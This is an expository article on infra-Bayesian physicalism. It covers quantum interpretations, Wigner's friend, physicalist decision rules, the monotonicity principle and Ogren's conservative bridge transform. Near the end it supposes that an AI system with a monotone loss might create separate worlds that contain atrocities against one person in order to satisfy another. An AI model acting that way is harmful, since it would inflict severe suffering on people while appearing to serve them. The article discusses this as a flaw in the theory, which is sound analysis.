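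If the tape shows the result 1, it carries no information about how the agent would have responded to 0. A measurement of the whole system can detect that response, because both components of the state still exist and can interfere. The physical world therefore depends more often on what the agent would do after seeing 0 than one could tell from the tape alone.

The study reports that the disagreement seems to vanish as the number of actions grows, and leaves this for further work. The three-output example suggests that this happens because more actions allow more policies that respond differently to 0, and Murphy can divide his mass among them. For the equal superposition, a direct calculation gives an ultraprobability of 0.134 with two actions, 0.219 with three, 0.402 with ten and 0.490 with a hundred, approaching the Copenhagen value of 1/2.

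The same qubit disproves the claim that only one copy of the agent exists. If that were true, the ultraprobability that at least one of the two copies is missing would be 1. The study measures the qubit and tape with an observable that has three results.

| Result | Actual policy | Other action after 0 only | Other action after 1 only | Other action after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
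| second | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| third | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

If a copy is missing, α must contain one of the three alternative policies. Only the first result can occur under the actual policy, and its probabilities under the alternatives sum to 1/4 + 1/4 + 0 = 1/2. Murphy can therefore omit a copy with probability at most 1/2, which means both copies exist with probability at least 1/2. The exact figure for each copy gives a stronger bound, because Murphy can omit each with probability at most 0.134, so both exist with probability at least 1 − 2 × 0.134 = 0.732.

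The result resembles many-worlds, since copies that have seen different things can coexist, but a branch with a non-zero amplitude need not contain a realized copy. In the Copenhagen interpretation, the probability of a partial history equals the total probability of its continuations. In the physicalist model, however, the ultraprobability that no copy sees a partial history can be lower than the ultraprobability that no copy sees any of its continuations. The belief then allows a copy to exist at one moment with no realized successor at the next, so branches can seem to disappear. The study notes this difference but does not explain it.

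### Losses in the short and the long run

A physicalist agent's loss depends on which copies of it are realized. In the study, the loss is determined by the realized copy with the best prospects. This makes the agent more optimistic than a Copenhagen agent, and its expected loss under any policy is at most the Copenhagen loss for the same policy.

The physicalist expected loss can be strictly lower than the Copenhagen expected loss. Suppose the agent incurs a loss of 1 if it sees outcome 1 and no loss if it sees outcome 0. With the qubit in an equal superposition, the expected Copenhagen loss is 1/2. The physicalist loss is 0 whenever a copy that saw outcome 0 is realized, so with two actions its highest expected value is 0.134.

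The study also argues that the gap can persist over a long period. If the agent measures the same qubit T times and never disturbs it, every result matches the first. The expected Copenhagen loss is T/2, and according to the study, the physicalist loss is lower by an amount proportional to T. This argument needs a closer check because the agent has many more policies over many rounds, and in the single-round case, adding many actions narrowed the gap between the two interpretations.

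The optimal physicalist and Copenhagen losses do agree in the long run under two conditions. The agent's observation must completely determine the state of the environment, so that observations can serve as the states of a decision process. This process must also be communicating, meaning that for any two states, some policy has a positive chance of reaching the second from the first. The theorem bounds any policy's physicalist loss above by its own Copenhagen loss, and below by the best possible Copenhagen loss minus an amount that grows more slowly than T. In the limit, the best policy's average loss per round is therefore the same in both interpretations.

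The proof uses the bound on rare events:

1. In a communicating process, an unlucky start costs only a bounded amount, because the agent can always get back to a good state.
2. It follows, by a standard inequality for sums of random steps, that under any policy the total loss is very unlikely to fall far below the minimum expected loss.
3. A run with such a low loss is therefore an event with a tiny Born probability, so the ultraprobability that no copy experiences it is close to 1.
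4. In those worlds even the luckiest realized copy has a loss close to the minimum, so the agent's worst case is close to it too.

A policy that is optimal for a Copenhagen agent is therefore nearly optimal for a physicalist in the long run, and the study also proves the converse. The agreement doesn't extend to every policy, because even in a communicating process, an agent may choose an action that leaves it stuck where its first observation put it.

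A process that is not communicating splits into separate parts, each of which is communicating. One-way transitions between parts are impossible, because repeating a unitary operation on a finite system eventually brings it arbitrarily close to its starting state. The first observation determines which part the agent is in, and the agent stays there. The two interpretations may give different weights to the losses in different parts, but they still lead to the same policies in the long run because the agent cannot choose its part.

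### Wigner's friend

The agreement covers ordinary situations, in which no one performs an interference experiment on an observer. Eugene Wigner's thought experiment removes this restriction. A friend inside a sealed laboratory measures the spin of a particle in an equal superposition of up and down, and then takes action 0 or action 1. Wigner, outside, measures the whole laboratory, including the friend. He can get four results. The results 0+ and 0− are different superpositions of "up, action 0" and "down, action 0", and 1+ and 1− are the corresponding superpositions for action 1.

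If the friend takes action 0 whatever she sees, unitary evolution leaves the laboratory exactly in the state 0+, so Wigner is certain to observe 0+. A friend who believes that her own measurement collapsed the state expects him to get 0+ or 0− with equal probability. In the physicalist model, a copy of Wigner who observes 0+ is certain to be realized.

The difference affects what the friend should do. Suppose her loss is 0 if Wigner's result is 0+, 10 if it is 0−, and 1 if it is 1+ or 1−.

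| The friend's policy | Expected loss, unitary evolution | Expected loss if her measurement collapses the state |
|---|---|---|
| always action 0 | 0 | 5 |
| action 0 after up, action 1 after down | 3 | 3 |
| always action 1 | 1 | 1 |

A friend who believes in collapse always takes action 1 to avoid any chance of 0−. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* finds that, with this kind of loss, the physicalist friend always takes action 0, the best choice under unitary evolution.

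A reader of the study objected that this does not make the Copenhagen interpretation inconsistent. Wigner and his friend disagree only about when the collapse happened, not about what either of them measures. The interpretation can also be read as a tool for predicting results, in which collapse is a step in the calculation rather than a physical process. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the friend still has to decide whether to apply the collapse before she chooses her policy, and the two options lead to different actions.

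### What remains of the Born rule

The many-worlds interpretation has two main problems, according to *Decoherence, Branching, and the Born Rule* (2023). It has to explain how a quantum state gives rise to something that looks like a classical world, and what probability means when every result occurs. A common answer to the first is decoherence, which suppresses interference between branches. The second problem is to justify the Born rule.

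Some philosophers and physicists try to derive the Born rule. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, start from the short interval after the branches have split but before the observer has registered the result, when she doesn't know which branch she is in. They argue against considering all the branches equally likely, which would contradict the Born rule. The Deutsch–Wallace theorem is instead an attempt to derive the usual quantum probabilities from the theory of rational decision. Critics have called this theorem redundant for practical purposes. March, in *Is the Deutsch-Wallace theorem redundant?*, replies that without it the Born rule would not be established as a prediction of Everettian quantum mechanics.

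The physicalist model assumes the Born rule for every observable in its first step, so it is not an alternative to these derivations. If another rule supplied the probabilities, reading the tape would give an upper limit in terms of that rule. The model therefore does not explain why the squared length of a component should be a probability in a universe whose quantum state never collapses. It shows how to get from probabilities for single observables to a belief about which copies of an agent exist, without treating one observable as more real than the others. By comparison, the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation gives position a special status by adding definite particle positions to the quantum state.

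The model assigns a result to every observable, including unmeasured ones. Another reader asked how probabilities over such results could reproduce interference. Kosoy answered that Bell's inequality, the best-known obstacle, rules out only theories in which the hidden results obey a locality condition. The inequality also assumes ordinary probability distributions and a single world, and the physicalist model has neither. She added that she did not know whether the model is local in any useful sense and had no strong reason to think it is.

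## How does a physicalist agent choose, and must it welcome every further computation?

A physicalist agent ranks policies by their highest expected loss, as other infra-Bayesian agents do. But its loss depends on computations rather than on its own actions and observations. The loss is a function of a pair (y, α), where y gives the output of every program and α is the set of computational universes compatible with the physical world.

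The loss can't depend directly on the physical state, because each hypothesis describes physics in its own terms. An agent that wants paperclips may find that the best theory of the world includes only quantum fields. Giving every hypothesis a translation from fields to paperclips would add another bridge rule, with the usual defects. Kosoy and Appel therefore assign value to computations alone.

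Kosoy told Filan that a physicalist agent values a simulation of a thing as much as the thing itself. One universe might run on quantum mechanics and simulate a classical world, while another runs on classical mechanics and simulates a quantum world. If both run the same computations with the same outputs, the agent can't prefer one to the other.

### The decision rule

The agent evaluates a policy π in three steps:

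1. Transform each hypothesis, drop its physical states and average the results by the prior, as described earlier. Call the resulting belief Λ.
2. Remove all mass outside C_π, the set of pairs (y, α) that are consistent with the agent following π.
3. Take the largest expected loss that any remaining contribution gives.

In symbols, the loss of π is

(Λ ∩ ⊤_{C_π})(L) = max over θ in Λ of Σ θ(y, α) · L(y, α), where the sum runs over the pairs in C_π.

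The agent chooses the policy that makes this number lowest. As in Newcomb's problem, the cases that contradict the policy have no loss, so Murphy gains nothing from them.

The agent from earlier enters a red or a green room and raises its left or right hand. In this example, its loss in a red room is 0.2 for left and 0.6 for right, and its loss in a green room is 0.9 for left and 0.5 for right. It has three hypotheses: the world contains it only in a red room (weight 0.5), only in a green room (weight 0.3), or in both (weight 0.2). If there are two copies, the loss is the lower of the two copies' losses.

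| Action in red, in green | Only red | Only green | Both | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| left, right | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| right, left | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| right, right | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The best policy is to raise the left hand in a red room and the right hand in a green one. If both rooms exist and the copy in the red room raises its left hand, the other copy's action makes no difference. Kosoy and Appel therefore expect that hypotheses with too many copies to predict anything will usually have little influence on the agent. A hypothesis with no copies has no influence, so the agent gives more attention to hypotheses that explain its existence.

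The same rule can measure how well a given program chooses. Kosoy and Appel consider the probability that a policy drawn at random from some baseline distribution does at least as well as the program's actual policy. They call the negative logarithm of this probability the program's "physicalist intelligence". If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, the score is 10, using base-2 logarithms.

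### Copies with false memories

The agent still needs a rule for which pairs (y, α) belong to C_π. The naive rule requires the agent's program G to return π(h) for every history h in the universe y. This makes the agent responsible for everything any copy of it does, including copies that someone starts with false memories.

Suppose an agent first stays or goes, then sees a light, then acts again. Its policy is to stay, but someone starts a copy of it that remembers going and seeing a red light. Under the naive rule, the agent has to choose its policy partly for the sake of this copy. Kosoy told Filan that such an agent can't rely on its memory, so it can't learn anything with certainty.

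Kosoy and Appel's fair rule requires G to return π(h) only if h passes two tests:

- At every earlier step in h, all the universes in α agree that G returns the action recorded in h.
- Any outputs that the agent's computer reported in h are correct in y.

The copy that remembers going fails the first test, because G returns "stay" at the start. A copy with a true-looking memory of staying also fails if the world never ran the agent's first step, because α then contains universes with either answer. In both cases, the agent treats the copy's behaviour as an outside event. The required continuity is logical, not physical. Sleep or anaesthesia doesn't break it, because the sequence of actions and observations resumes where it stopped.

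The first test checks actions but not observations. If the agent did stay, and someone then starts a copy with a false memory of the light that followed, the copy passes. A copy with a longer false memory usually fails, because to pass, the world would have had to run the agent at every intermediate step.

Kosoy and Appel call this definition tentative. Their one result in its favour is that C_π depends only on what π does after histories that π could produce. A proof that agents can learn under the fair rule would support the definition much better.

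### The loss of a selfish agent

A selfish agent cares only about its own experiences, so it starts with an ordinary loss function L over complete histories. To turn this into a loss over computations, Kosoy and Appel consider the histories that the agent has experienced, meaning those in which the world has computed every one of its actions. The physicalized loss is

L_phys(y, α) = min over experienced histories h of max over complete histories d that continue h of L(d).

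For example, suppose one copy lives its full span with a loss of 0.4. Another copy's life ends halfway, when its loss could still have been anything from 0.1 to 0.7. The unfinished life counts as 0.7, the loss of its worst continuation. The agent's loss is that of the better-off copy, 0.4. If only the second copy exists, the agent's loss is 0.7.

If there is one copy and it lives its full span, the physicalized loss equals the ordinary loss. Kosoy and Appel admit that the definition is otherwise somewhat arbitrary.

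### Gliders and diamonds

Other agents care about things they may never observe. Kosoy and Appel's main example is an agent that wants as many gliders as possible in Conway's Game of Life. The game takes place on a grid of cells that are alive or dead, and each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Gliders are small patterns that travel across the grid.

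The relevant program computes a cell's state t steps later from the cells that can influence it, a square of side 2t + 1. A region of the game's history counts as realized if it includes all earlier cells that could have influenced any cell in it, and if the program produces the states recorded there in every universe in α. The agent's loss is again a minimum over realized regions, with the rest of the grid's history filled in to make the loss as high as possible. If the loss is 1/(1 + n) for n gliders at a certain time, and a realized region contains three gliders at that time, the agent's loss is at most 1/4.

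An agent that wants diamonds can use a theory of physics in place of the rules of the game. It must choose a theory in which "diamond" has a definition, such as classical chemistry or quantum mechanics, and different choices could give different results in unfamiliar universes. Kosoy and Appel don't know how to extend the method to theories that involve chance.

### When physicalism changes nothing

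If a world has a sharp boundary between agent and environment, a physicalist agent should behave like an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent. Kosoy and Appel prove this for causal laws, which are laws that come from sets of ordinary environments.

A law W translates into a physicalist hypothesis if the complete history is treated as the physical state and the agent's responses as the programs. The agent is completely uncertain about its responses, and W supplies the history. In the bridge transform of this hypothesis, α can contain every policy that could have produced the history, so the world needs to run only the responses that the agent actually gave. For each policy π, the highest expected value of the physicalized loss then equals that of the ordinary loss under W(π).

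The result requires that W be causal and that the histories it allows under a policy agree with what the agent's computer would output under that policy. Together, these conditions prevent the computer from simulating the agent in any situation other than its actual one. The result still holds if the computer can also run programs unrelated to the agent, provided the agent's beliefs about those programs don't depend on its policy.

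It can fail for pseudocausal laws such as counterfactual mugging. If Omega predicts the agent by simulating it in a situation that didn't arise, a selfish physicalist counts the simulation as one of its own experiences. Kosoy and Appel haven't worked this out, but they suggest that it may be harmless if Omega stops each simulation early, because an interrupted copy gets its worst continuation and so is unlikely to be the best-off copy.

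### The monotonicity principle

Because the original bridge transform is downward closed, Murphy can always shrink α to a smaller set α′ that still contains y, so that the world realizes more computations. He can therefore replace the loss L(y, α) with

L*(y, α) = max over α′ ⊆ α with y in α′ of L(y, α′).

L and L* have the same highest expected value under Λ, and L* never rises when α shrinks. The agent therefore behaves as if realizing more computations could never increase its loss, whatever loss function we give it. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle and require every loss function to satisfy it from the start. The derivation is exact for naive counterfactuals, which depend only on y. Fair counterfactuals can exclude some of the smaller sets, which leaves Murphy fewer to choose from.

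Kosoy illustrates the principle with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The world may run the agent in neither room, in one of them, or in both. The principle requires

L(neither) ≥ L(red only) ≥ L(both) and L(neither) ≥ L(green only) ≥ L(both).

It doesn't restrict how red compares with green. Suppose we try to describe an agent that would rather not exist than be in the green room, because that room is a torture chamber.

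| The world runs the agent in | Intended loss L | Effective loss L* |
|---|---|---|
| neither room | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| the red room only | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| the green room only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| both rooms | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent now has no reason to prefer an empty world to one with only the green room. It is also indifferent to adding a green room to a world that has a red one, although it was meant to consider the addition much worse.

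Kosoy explained the intuition behind this result to Filan. For all the agent knows, something smaller than quantum fields might encode any number of suffering people. If the agent prefers that a program not run, its worst case is always that the program runs somewhere and the agent can't prevent it.

It follows that, for a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and an extra copy of itself is never bad. For an agent with wider concerns, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and an extra, disconnected world is never bad, however much suffering it contains. These comparisons assume that the programs' outputs stay the same and that the new computations don't displace others, so an agent can still object to a program that uses up computing power needed for a better one.

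Most people would reject these conclusions, since they can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. A year after publishing the theory, Kosoy still considered this conflict the strongest objection to it.

### Possible replies

Kosoy and Appel offered four responses, ranked roughly by plausibility. The highest-ranked is that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but humans are not perfect physicalists. People took centuries to stop treating their own minds as special, and evolution never required them to. A theory of human preferences might then need an extra part that specifies, for instance, which of several copies "I" will experience.

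Kosoy later sketched an agent of this kind, which she calls transcartesian. It treats one other agent, its user, as special, but not itself. Each of its hypotheses includes a map from physical states to the user's history, and the agent's loss can depend on that history without any monotonicity constraint. But because the map is a bridge rule, the agent may come to believe that the user lives in a simulation when a pure physicalist would not.

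Another possibility is that the formalism is wrong. Kosoy and Appel noted that keeping only the largest sets α would avoid the principle. They expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn, because a more detailed description of the world would no longer only narrow its beliefs.

Their third suggestion is that every death is the agent's first, so the agent can't be sure what follows, and a reasonable prior gives some weight to an afterlife. Death is then better than the worst case, and someone who seems to prefer death to torture may just doubt that death is final. This treats the preference as a belief, which seems wrong for people who are convinced that death is final and would still choose it over torture.

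The last response is to accept the principle, with all its consequences.

Kosoy and Appel also argued that the practical harm might be limited. An AI system that learned a person's loss function in its monotone form would choose badly between the destruction of everything and a future worse than that, but things would already have gone very wrong if those were the only options. The system might also create several disconnected worlds, some of them terrible, because only the best one counts. It would usually have no reason to do this, except when it had to satisfy several people at once. In that case, it could make one world that suits Alice and contains atrocities against Bob, and a separate one that suits Bob. Kosoy and Appel warned that they might have overlooked other failures.

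### The conservative bridge transform

In 2025, Marcus Ogren presented a version of the theory without the monotonicity principle, and credited the mathematics to Kosoy. It drops the requirement that beliefs be closed under shrinking α. A computationalist hypothesis, in Ogren's terms, is an ultracontribution on pairs (y, α) that meets two conditions:

1. It has mass only on pairs with y in α.
2. Each of its members passes the bridge transform's test, with α in place of the physical state.

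Under these conditions, the agent can be certain that a program is not realized. For example, if a program has outputs 0 and 1, the set of all contributions with mass only on (0, {0, 1}) and (1, {0, 1}) satisfies both conditions.

The conditions also imply, sensibly, that if one program's output determines whether the world runs another, the world must run the first program too. Suppose P can only output 0 or 1, and the world runs Q exactly when P outputs 1. If α contained universes with both outputs of P, the belief would have to allow either universe to be the true one with the same α. But α determines whether Q runs, so α can't contain universes with both outputs, which means the world runs P.

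To obtain such a belief from a physical hypothesis, the conservative bridge transform modifies the original, liberal one:

1. Apply the liberal transform.
2. Keep only the maximal contributions, those that can't be extended by adding mass or by moving mass to a larger α.
3. Apply every map s from Γ to Γ to the universe y in these, and delete any mass that leaves α.
4. Take the closed convex hull, and add every contribution that lies below one of its members in mass.

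In effect, a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis requires it to. Suppose a world contains the agent only in a red room, and the agent's loss is 1 if the world runs it in a green room and 0 otherwise. The liberal transform allows α to shrink from {LL, LR} to {LL}, so the agent's worst-case loss is 1 whatever it does. The conservative transform allows only {LL, LR} when the agent raises its left hand and {RL, RR} when it raises its right. The worst-case loss is therefore 0, and the agent has a reason to keep the world this way.

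A physicalist agent can now consider a world worse than nothing, and a selfish one no longer has to judge its situation by its best-off copy. A physicalist agent can also object to running a detailed simulation of a suffering person, and instead use rougher methods to predict how that person would react. Ogren notes that this caution might prevent an agent from learning, and suggests the agent could ignore such harms on a single trusted computer.

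Computationalist hypotheses behave well mathematically. Mixtures, intersections and convex hulls of them are again computationalist hypotheses.

This gives up the refinement property that Kosoy and Appel wanted to protect. Ogren's counterexample has two computational universes, 1 and 2, and a single physical state.

| Belief before the transform | Pairs (y, α) after the liberal transform | After the conservative transform |
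|---|---|---|
| either universe may be true | (1, {1}), (2, {2}), (1, {1, 2}), (2, {1, 2}) | (1, {1, 2}), (2, {1, 2}) |
| universe 1 is true | (1, {1}) | (1, {1}) |

Under the liberal transform, the more precise belief that universe 1 is true only removes possibilities. Under the conservative transform, it produces the pair (1, {1}), which the vaguer belief had excluded. An agent with the vaguer belief is certain that physics determines nothing about the computation, but once it learns the answer, it becomes certain that physics does determine something about it. If its loss is 1 when the computation is realized and 0 otherwise, learning the answer raises its worst-case loss from 0 to 1.

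Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle still expresses something true about learning. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't learn with confidence that a program is not running anywhere, and this limits the guarantees any version of the theory can offer. The new version also leaves the quantum results uncertain, because several of their proofs use the principle.

### Learning and other gaps

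Nobody has proved a general regret bound for physicalist agents that learn about an unknown world. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy described the simplest bounds she expected to hold. If the agent can run an experiment without incurring any loss, and the experiment reveals which universe it is in, its loss should be about what it would have been had it known this from the start. The same should hold for a computation that the agent can run without incurring any loss.

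Kosoy has since sketched a more ambitious definition. Learning about the physical universe is impossible in general because some mistakes are irreversible, as in the earlier two-door example. But an agent with enough computing power can learn about mathematics by running programs. In her sketch, a learner runs computations on a simulator during a training phase and then writes a program for a controller, which acts in the world. The learner's average regret over different lengths of training must shrink to 0.

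This criterion ignores the side effects of the computations the learner runs, including any loss those computations contain. Without this exception, unlimited experiments would usually be impossible, but it is awkward for a theory in which only computations matter. The criterion also has to be lenient about random choices. A learner often needs to test programs at random so that Murphy can't prepare for the tests, but if the world runs enough copies of the learner, some of them will draw even a very unlikely sample. Kosoy stated the criterion but did not prove that any agent meets it.

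The choice of bridge transform is also unsettled. Ogren proposes looking for a list of axioms that only one transform satisfies. That transform could be the liberal version, the conservative version, or a better one.

Two of Kosoy's proposals for aligning AI systems depend on this theory. In the first, PreDCA, an AI system identifies the agents that preceded it, infers what they value and helps them. The second is physicalist superimitation, which she has renamed computational superimitation. She wants the theory to be far more developed, and its assumptions extensively tested, before anyone builds a superintelligent system on it.
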